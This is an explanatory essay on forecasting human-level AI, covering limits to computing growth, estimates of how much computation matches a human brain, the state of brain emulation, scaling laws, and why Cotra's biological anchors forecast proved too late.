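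Supply is a nearer concern, because companies are adding data centers faster than the grid can power them. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI examined whether a developer could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 400 times the largest run known by mid-2026. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on their study and reports that four possible bottlenecks would probably not prevent it:

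- **Power:** data center sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts would probably be available, and a developer could divide a run among several sites.
- **Chips:** manufacturers could plausibly supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s.
- **Data:** text would keep growing, and images, video and sound would add much more.
- **Delay:** a training run consists of steps that have to follow one another, and each takes some minimum time, but this would not yet limit a run of that size.

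The power estimate has little margin. At the H100's peak efficiency, 2 × 10^29 operations on 16-bit numbers take 1.4 × 10^17 joules. That is 17 gigawatts for 100 days, or 5.5 gigawatts for 300, before counting cooling or idle time. A single site could manage it only with more efficient chips, lower precision or a much longer run. The DeepMind paper also notes that training compute was growing unusually fast, at about fourfold a year, while mobile phone use grew twofold a year at its peak and solar power capacity 1.5-fold.

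### Replacing one technology with another

Engineers still have several ways to improve chips without shrinking transistors much, such as stacking them. In June 2026 IBM presented a chip with stacked transistors. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it has nearly twice the density of IBM's 2 nm chip from 2021 and up to 70% better energy efficiency. Doubling density in the five years since 2021 is faster than A14's pace but less than half as fast as Moore's law. Products may follow within about five years, though stacked layers are harder to cool.

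Packaging joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one. Blackwell already consists of two large chips in one package. This reduces the time and energy needed to move data, but each added chip still costs money and uses power. TSMC (2026) also plans a process called A12 for 2029 that delivers power through the back of the chip, leaving more room at the front for signal wires.

Specialized chips leave out circuits that AI does not need. Ho and colleagues counted 148,000 transistors on the H100 for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare multiplier might need about 5,000. They estimated the overhead at roughly a factor of ten after allowing for the parts of the chip that serve other number formats. A more specialized design could remove some of this overhead, but it would run fewer kinds of programs.

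Lower precision has saved a lot of energy. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts the energy of a multiplication about sixteenfold, and Blackwell chips can already use 4-bit numbers for some work. Only two more halvings remain before each number is a single bit. The gains from specialization and lower precision are both limited, so neither can sustain an exponential trend for long.

In the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil argued that growth in computing power will continue after any one technology reaches its limits, because another will replace it. He described each technology as following an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and a leveling off. As one levels off, the pressure to replace it grows, and its successor continues the overall trend. Kurzweil counted five such technologies in computing (electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors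 and integrated circuits) and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He also argued that the growth itself speeds up. By his figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

Growth has not sped up as claimed so far. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips show a doubling every 1.7 years, while the law implies a doubling in less than a year. The two series measure different machines, but energy efficiency is also improving more slowly than before, and the faster growth in total computing power comes mainly from spending.

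The claim about succession has more in its favor. The FinFET solved the leakage problem, and when clock speeds stalled, parallel chips kept computing power per dollar growing for programs that could use them. Yet these were improvements to silicon integrated circuits, which have had no successor in over sixty years. *Splitting Infinity* counters such optimism by arguing that the industry "has saturated many S-curves already", beginning with Dennard scaling. Five past successions, chosen in hindsight, do not guarantee a sixth. Some other computing trends have slowed without a successor restoring their pace. Growth in the density of magnetic storage has become very slow, according to MIT Technology Review, and the capacity of optical fiber is flattening.

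Perkowitz (2026), in *The physics of novel computation*, surveyed possible successors to current hardware, including circuits that communicate in spikes, as neurons do, and devices that use the spin of electrons. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, noted that engineers had circumvented some earlier limits, but warned that the difficulties of emerging technologies may point to limits nobody has yet identified. If an improved silicon process takes five to seven years to reach high-volume production, a new technology that is still in the laboratory in 2026 is unlikely to replace silicon before the 2030s.

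Growth may also slow long before a technology reaches its ceiling. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, multiplies the growth rate of hardware efficiency by a factor that falls toward zero as efficiency approaches its maximum. On that assumption, chips would fall behind the current trend well before 2043 and approach the CMOS ceiling only gradually.

Informed observers disagree about how much this matters. In the MIT Technology Review article, Volkan Gurses argued that the industry had turned to "brute force", building ever-bigger data centers, because, in the words of the magazine's *The Download* (2026), the "easy descent has now stalled". Google DeepMind's paper holds that physical limits are too distant to affect AI timelines. It cites Lloyd, who calculated that an 18-month doubling cannot continue past 2250, and the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who used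 the expansion of the universe to derive a limit of about 600 years.

The two judgments are compatible. Gurses also thought the ultimate limits were remote, placing present chips nearly six orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum. The DeepMind paper's detailed case extends only to 2030 and depends on developers being willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, so it is adequate for a forecast of the next few years. The limits of CMOS become relevant for a forecast that reaches the 2040s, like Kurzweil's date of 2045, and Lloyd's calculation and the age of the universe are not useful for that.

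### If spending leveled off

Total installed computing power could keep growing for a long time after companies stopped raising their budgets. Suppose the computing power sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, as Epoch AI estimates, and spending then stays constant while price-performance improves by 49% a year. If sales in the last year before the change are counted as 1, earlier sales were 0.4, 0.16 and so on, so the installed total is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. Sales of 1.49 in the following year raise the total by 89%, and sales of 2.22 the year after raise it by 70%. Growth then settles toward 49% a year.

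After five years the installed total would be about 13 times as large, compared with 98 times on the present trend, and it would take ten years to reach 98 times. These figures ignore the retirement of old chips, which makes little difference while new chips far outnumber them. If price-performance also stopped improving, and chips lasted five years, the total would triple and then stop growing.

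The table compares longer-run rates under different limits.

| What continues to improve | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and price-performance, at the present pace | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Price-performance, with constant spending | 49% | 5.8 years |
| Energy efficiency, with a constant electricity supply | 31% | 8.6 years |
| Manufacturing processes only, with A14's energy savings and constant electricity | 10–13% | 19–24 years |

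Constant spending might also slow improvements in price-performance, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. If research stopped growing and each doubling still needed 14% more of it than the last, successive doublings would take 1.7 years, 1.9 years, 2.2 years and so on. Ten doublings would take about 33 years instead of 17. AI systems that do chip research could change this by increasing the research effort without adding people.

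Slower growth in computing capacity would matter most if it came between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models that stage and expects power, cooling and construction to limit growth well before fundamental physics does. In its example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computation as human-level AI, and usable capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If developers had twice the capacity they needed when they reached human level, the remaining fiftyfold increase would take about 16 years, or just over four if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year.

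## How much computation matches a human brain

To predict when human-level hardware will arrive, a forecaster needs a value for N, the computing speed that matches a human brain. Published estimates range from 10^12 to more than 10^21 operations per second, and simulating the brain's individual molecules would take about 10^43. The estimates differ partly because researchers know too little about neurons and partly because people define a match differently.

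*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) looks for a computing speed that would be enough, with the right software, for any cognitive task a human brain can perform. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Copying a particular brain will probably take more computing power, depending on how closely the copy must follow the original.

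### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with a piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers could already reproduce. Circuits in the retina detect edges and movement in the image that falls on it, and about a million nerve fibers carry the results to the brain. Moravec put the output at a million detections, repeated ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

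10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

The weakest step is the factor of 100,000, which is a ratio of volumes. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would give 10^12. Moravec scaled by neuron count for his mid-1980s estimate of 10^13, but later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

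Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. Bostrom pointed out that nobody knew enough about the cortex to write such programs, and that people might learn how only after building a human-equivalent AI by less efficient means. In that case, the first such AI would need a faster computer than Moravec's estimate suggests.

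The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. Bostrom thought that any bias would make the estimate too high, because edge detection is a basic function that evolution has probably optimized more than higher thought. Carlsmith was less confident, partly because robot vision programs may not do everything the retina does. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells use at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. If each of the million output cells needed that much, the retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and the brain 10^18. But a network trained to predict a cell's every pulse need not be an efficient way to do what the cell does, and Carlsmith gave these higher figures little weight.

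Similar calculations from other tissue give 10^14 to 10^15. Kurzweil estimated 10^14 from programs that locate sounds, and 10^15 from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. Eric Drexler compared deep learning systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded that 10^15 was enough. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these writers assumed that the poorly understood parts of the brain take about as much computation to imitate as the well understood ones.

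### Counting synapses

The other common method is to count the signals between neurons. A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, and each signal raises or lowers the neuron's voltage a little. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to its synapses with other cells.

Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal, counting each bit as one operation:

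10^11 × 5 × 10^3 × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

The paper puts the human brain's processing power at 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire together, making their activity redundant.

The firing rate in Bostrom's product is far too high. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that the brain's energy supply limits neurons in the human cortex to an average of 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With Carlsmith's preferred rate of 0.1 to 1 per second, Bostrom's product falls to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15. Correcting the firing rate therefore closes most of the thousandfold gap between Bostrom's two thresholds without assuming any redundancy.

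Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and made a fuller version of the calculation. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach a synapse every second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each:

- At the low end, a program adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is a single addition. Low precision would do, because a synapse seems to store only a few bits.
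- At the high end, the program also follows the current through the synapse as it rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. One published estimate puts this at 40 FLOP, and Carlsmith added a margin for other complications.

This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes about as much computation, since 10^11 neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each also need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning should fit in the same range. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse based on the activity on both sides of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update.

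Neurons also communicate through slowly diffusing chemicals, direct electrical connections and electric fields, and other brain cells called glia send signals too. Carlsmith added no computation to his estimate for these kinds of signaling. Most are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary spikes, or less clearly involved in thinking.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He described the calculations as back-of-the-envelope and warned that the experts who agreed to talk may have been more sympathetic to low figures than neuroscientists in general.

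The estimate depends heavily on whether a program computes something at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Neurons may also process signals in their dendrites, the branches on which most synapses sit. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the behavior of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Running that network takes about 10^10 FLOP/s, so simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

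Neuroscientists cannot yet settle which details matter, because they do not know what most of the brain's circuits are for. Better measurements might not be enough to settle it. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of an old microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter everything. The methods revealed interesting patterns, but not how the chip processes information.

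A third approach, from AI Impacts, estimates how many times per second signals cross connections in the brain and compares this with how many links per second supercomputers can follow through a network. If the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as those supercomputers, it performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reported this result without vetting it, and there is no obvious reason why brains and supercomputers should share that ratio.

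### Limits set by energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit limits how many bits the brain can erase each second. Carlsmith quoted a 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg that divides 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules to get a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second. But Landauer's minimum, kT ln 2, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so the limit should be nearer 7 × 10^21.

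Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and nerve cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. If that held for the whole brain, the brain would process about 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second, close to the range estimated by counting synapses.

Even so, a limit on erased bits is not strictly a limit on the FLOP/s a computer needs. A physical process, such as flowing water, can use very little energy and still take a lot of computation to simulate. Carlsmith did not consider the method conclusive, but he thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the limit.

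### The cost of copying a particular brain

A brain emulation has to reproduce the behavior of a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also requires it to do so for the same internal reasons as that brain. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

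The cost depends on the model of the neuron. The simplest one in wide use, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, has a single changing quantity, the voltage V:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

Here, I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Each step takes a few additions and multiplications. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed from experiments on squid nerves, also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane. It reproduces the shape of real spikes but takes about a hundred times as much computation or more.

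The estimates of computation per neuron for these two models come from a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich. The last column shows those estimates multiplied by 10^11 neurons, excluding the computation needed for synapses.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient program for groups of neurons (Moravec) | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5,000–13,000 | 5 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15 |
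| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Network imitating a detailed neuron model | about 10^10 | 10^21 |

Modelers can add more detail by dividing each neuron into compartments with separate voltages. Two to five compartments may capture most of what dendrites do, although some models have thousands. Simulating every atom is not yet feasible. Even on specialized hardware, atom-level simulations of a single ion channel cover a few microseconds at most, while a channel can take milliseconds to open.

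In a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate the whole brain at different levels of detail. Their rough estimates start at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the estimates rise to 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the cells' detailed electrical behavior, 10^25 for one that includes their metabolism, and 10^43 for one that simulates the behavior of single molecules. Carlsmith noticed that 10^18 does not seem to match the method behind the other estimates, since 10^15 components at 10 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps per second come to 10^19.

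In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected emulation to require a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolic model, a range of seven orders of magnitude in computing power. Carlsmith noted that people who attend such workshops are not a random sample.

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when $1 million would buy each speed. For the spiking network, they estimated 2019 based on supercomputer trends and 2042 based on trends in ordinary computers. At late-2025 prices, AI chips with a combined peak of 10^18 FLOP/s cost about $13 million, so the earlier date was too optimistic.

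### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers used emulation to defend the equivalence premise, that there will be human-level AI. The argument has three premises of its own:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long, which here means within centuries.

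The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied that the brain is a machine. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Lucas argued that human minds can see the truth of such statements and so surpass every machine. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought does not work by following explicit rules.

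Chalmers replied that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain uses some special physical process, engineers could build a device that uses it too. This reply preserves the conclusion but not forecasts based on hardware. If Penrose were right, no number of FLOP/s would match a brain, and the growth of computing power would be little help in predicting when such a device will exist. Carlsmith, like Bostrom, set quantum theories of the mind aside.

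John Searle and Ned Block accepted that a computer might emulate the brain but denied that it would therefore have a mind. Chalmers disagreed, but for this argument he defined intelligence by behavior. A system that acts with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

Chalmers took more seriously the objection that something nonphysical, which nobody can emulate, affects what the brain does. He saw little evidence for this but did not think the question entirely settled.

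The second premise deserves more doubt than it usually gets. Chalmers supported it partly by pointing out that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, but this is true only in principle, since simulating a brain even at the molecular level would take 10^43 FLOP/s. In practice, emulation requires a much coarser level of simulation that still preserves the brain's behavior, and nobody has yet found one for any animal. Making copies of human brains more accurate would also not keep making them smarter, so emulation alone might not go beyond the human level.

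### How far brain mapping has come

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of how its neurons behave, and a computer that can run the model. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on all three up to September 2025.

| Animal | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half |
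| Fruit fly | Complete adult brain, and the brain and nerve cord of a male | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain scanned, with corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimeter of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% |
| Human | About one cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples in hospital patients |

The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and models built from its wiring have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

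Researchers make these maps by cutting preserved tissue into very thin slices, photographing them with electron microscopes and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. A one-millimeter fiber can appear in 50,000 images, so even rare errors break the trace. Software now does most of the tracing, and the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for zebrafish. At $100 each, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

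Scanning is also slow. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning one in the same time would take 48,000 of these microscopes. Only a handful of places in the world have several of them. The images of a human brain would fill at least two zettabytes (2 × 10^21 bytes) before compression. Methods that expand the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses may eventually make the work cheaper.

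Recording neural activity is even harder, because it has to happen in a living animal. No one has yet recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time in any species, and methods for recording large populations are usually too slow to detect individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to rule out complete recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains.

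The worm is the best evidence that computing power is not the main obstacle. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Simulating all the neurons with Hodgkin-Huxley models would take about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and one H100 is more than two million times as fast. Yet the best models reproduce only a few behaviors, such as crawling in a realistic zigzag. When researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and watched the others, the signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

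A group led by Wenlian Lu has already run a human-scale brain model on 14,000 GPUs, the type of chip also used to train AI models. The neurons and synapses were highly simplified, and without a map of a human brain, the model could not be a copy of any particular person's. The run showed that the computing is feasible, but the data needed for such a copy is still years away.

When computing limits emulation, the bottleneck is usually memory and communication. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single recent GPU can provide. It also needs one to two terabytes of memory, the capacity of four to seven of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Bostrom expected speed to be the bottleneck, but he assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse. At one signal per second, a synapse needs little arithmetic but just as much storage.

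### Dividing the largest data center by a brain

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so Colossus 2, which Epoch AI rates as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, has a peak of about 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second. The table shows this peak divided by several estimates of N.

| Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Brains matched |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 15 million |
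| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10^15 | 1.5 million |
| Bostrom, from synapses | 10^17 | 15,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | 1,500 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical behavior | 10^22 | 0.15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10^25 | 0.00015 |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, each H100 matches a human brain in raw speed. The whole site slightly exceeds 10^21 FLOP/s, so by his probabilities there is a better than 90% chance that it is fast enough to match at least one brain. It is too slow only for the more detailed kinds of brain emulation.

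These are peak speeds, and the larger numbers in the table would shrink if each brain also needed its own memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a moderately detailed emulation of a human brain, with five compartments per neuron, would need about as much memory as the original Colossus cluster, which had 100,000 H100s. A site fifteen times as powerful might hold about a dozen such emulations.

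After Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's threshold, other supercomputers passed the higher ones. Japan's Fugaku reached 4 × 10^17 operations per second in 2020, and El Capitan in the United States reached 1.7 × 10^18 in 2024. None of them became intelligent, because nobody had a program that would make them so. Speed alone was not sufficient, unless matching a human brain takes far more computation than most of these estimates.

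Defenders of the forecasts can fairly reply that the forecasters never said hardware alone was enough, since Bostrom and Kurzweil both forecast software separately. Moravec expected AI progress to follow the power of the machines researchers could afford, which for decades ran only a million instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have adequate hardware in the 2020s, which was about right for peak speed per dollar.

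The reply works better for Moravec than for Bostrom, whose guess of fifteen years for the neuroscience was too optimistic. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details matter as an open question. The software that has made fast hardware useful came mostly from training neural networks on large amounts of data, and training a system takes far more computation than running it.

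## From computing power to ability

Nobody knows how to write a program for most of what a mind does, so AI developers have the computer search for one. They start with a neural network, a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and train it on a task such as predicting the next word of a text. During training, the computer calculates after each batch of predictions how a small change to each parameter would have affected the error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

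In a simple network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per word, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out the adjustments takes about 4 more. Training a network with P parameters on D words therefore takes about

training compute = 6 × P × D

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments. These figures give a training total of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the published estimate of 3.1 × 10^23.

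A forecaster who expects human-level AI to come from training therefore needs to define N as the total number of operations it takes to produce a mind, rather than the speed at which the mind runs.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a network's error falls as developers use more training compute, larger networks or more data. For language models the error measures how low a probability the network gave to the correct next word, and it roughly follows a power law:

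error ∝ C^(−b)

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI estimated b at about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in training compute C lowers the error by about 11%. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that developers with more compute should enlarge the network and its training data by about the same factor. A developer with nine times the compute, for example, would roughly triple both.

These laws let developers estimate a large model's error at predicting words before they train it, but that error doesn't directly measure the model's ability to prove theorems or run a business. Researchers have to measure such abilities separately, and the results depend on the scale they choose. Neil Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The evaluator METR instead rates AI agents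 by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The rate of progress in ability can also change while training compute keeps growing at the same rate. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test results, rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

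So a scaling law describes how much a system improves with more computation, but not how much computation a human-level system needs. To estimate that, forecasters returned to comparisons with the human brain.

### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI (TAI) model. A model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020.

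Most of Cotra's weight went on estimates that start from the running speed of the brain:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words of text. Cotra set F at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because the network designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less sophisticated than the brain's.

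P is the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and Cotra thought that 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would match human speeds of reading, speaking and reacting. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centered her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. A network with P parameters needs K × P^α training examples, where K and α come from theory and experiments in machine learning.

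H, the effective horizon length, was the biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets this feedback after every word, while one that manages a company might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra thought models with short horizons could already do a lot of valuable work, such as customer service and routine programming. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years, so she considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

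In the middle of the short range, with H at about 30 seconds, her median of 10^32 FLOP implies

10^32 / (10^16 × 30) ≈ 3 × 10^14 examples

or about one per parameter. Making the horizon a thousand times longer makes training about a thousand times more expensive.

The table shows all six anchors, with medians and weights from Epoch AI's summary of the forecast.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
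|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback in up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback over years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback in 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback in 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
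| Evolution | All neural computation during animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Much more than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years (about 10^9 seconds), only a few times what training GPT-3 took. Cotra set the lifetime figure several orders of magnitude higher because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones, and because somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if so little computation were enough.

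To calculate the weighted average for any amount of computation, Cotra took the probability that it would be enough under each anchor, multiplied it by the anchor's weight and added up the results. The weights in the table, added in order from the anchor that needs the least computation, reach 30% at the genome anchor and 60% at the medium horizon, so the halfway point falls near 10^34 or 10^35. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

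Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. From 2025 on, she assumed that:

- a dollar would buy twice as much computing every 2.5 years, until the price had fallen by six orders of magnitude;
- spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy;
- better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

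The three rates are yearly growth factors of about 1.32, 1.41 and 1.32, so together they would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. In the model, the chance of transformative AI was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

### One wrong growth rate

By 2026, the forecast of the 2050s looked much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander examined the error using John Crox's 2025 comparison of the model's assumptions with newer data. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of the model, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox put the growth at 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in training compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. His figure for training compute matches the earlier figure for effective compute only by coincidence. Crox's estimate rests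 on data from 2020 to 2025 and on companies' plans for the next few years.

The expected 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 that follows from Cotra's long-run rates, presumably because she thought training runs would grow unusually fast until 2025. The difference matters, as a small calculation shows. Alexander put the distance from the models of 2020 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap takes

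t = 12 / log10(g) years

Counting from GPT-3 in mid-2020:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, Cotra's long-run rates | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold, the expected rate in Crox's comparison | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold, the same with algorithmic progress corrected | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, Crox's updated rate | 11.7 | 2032 |

The third row changes only the growth rate. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became 200% more efficient, so the rate rises from 3.6 to 3.6 × 3.0/1.3. That alone brings the date forward by almost nine years. As in Bostrom's calculation, errors in the requirement matter much less. A thousandfold increase delays the date by 5.4 years at 3.6-fold growth and by 2.9 years at 10.7-fold. This is why Alexander could say that the anchors hardly affected the outcome, and that dropping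 all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would leave the dates nearly unchanged.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was far off, and she wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 until each did as well as AlexNet had in 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but nobody can yet test a method directly on transformative AI.

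The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. But even the unadjusted 68% would have been far too low, so most of the error came from relying on image recognition.

Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power needed to develop a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year because of new training techniques and better data. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, improved a design called mixture of experts, in which each word passes through only a small part of the network. The network can then have many more parameters without needing much more computation per word.

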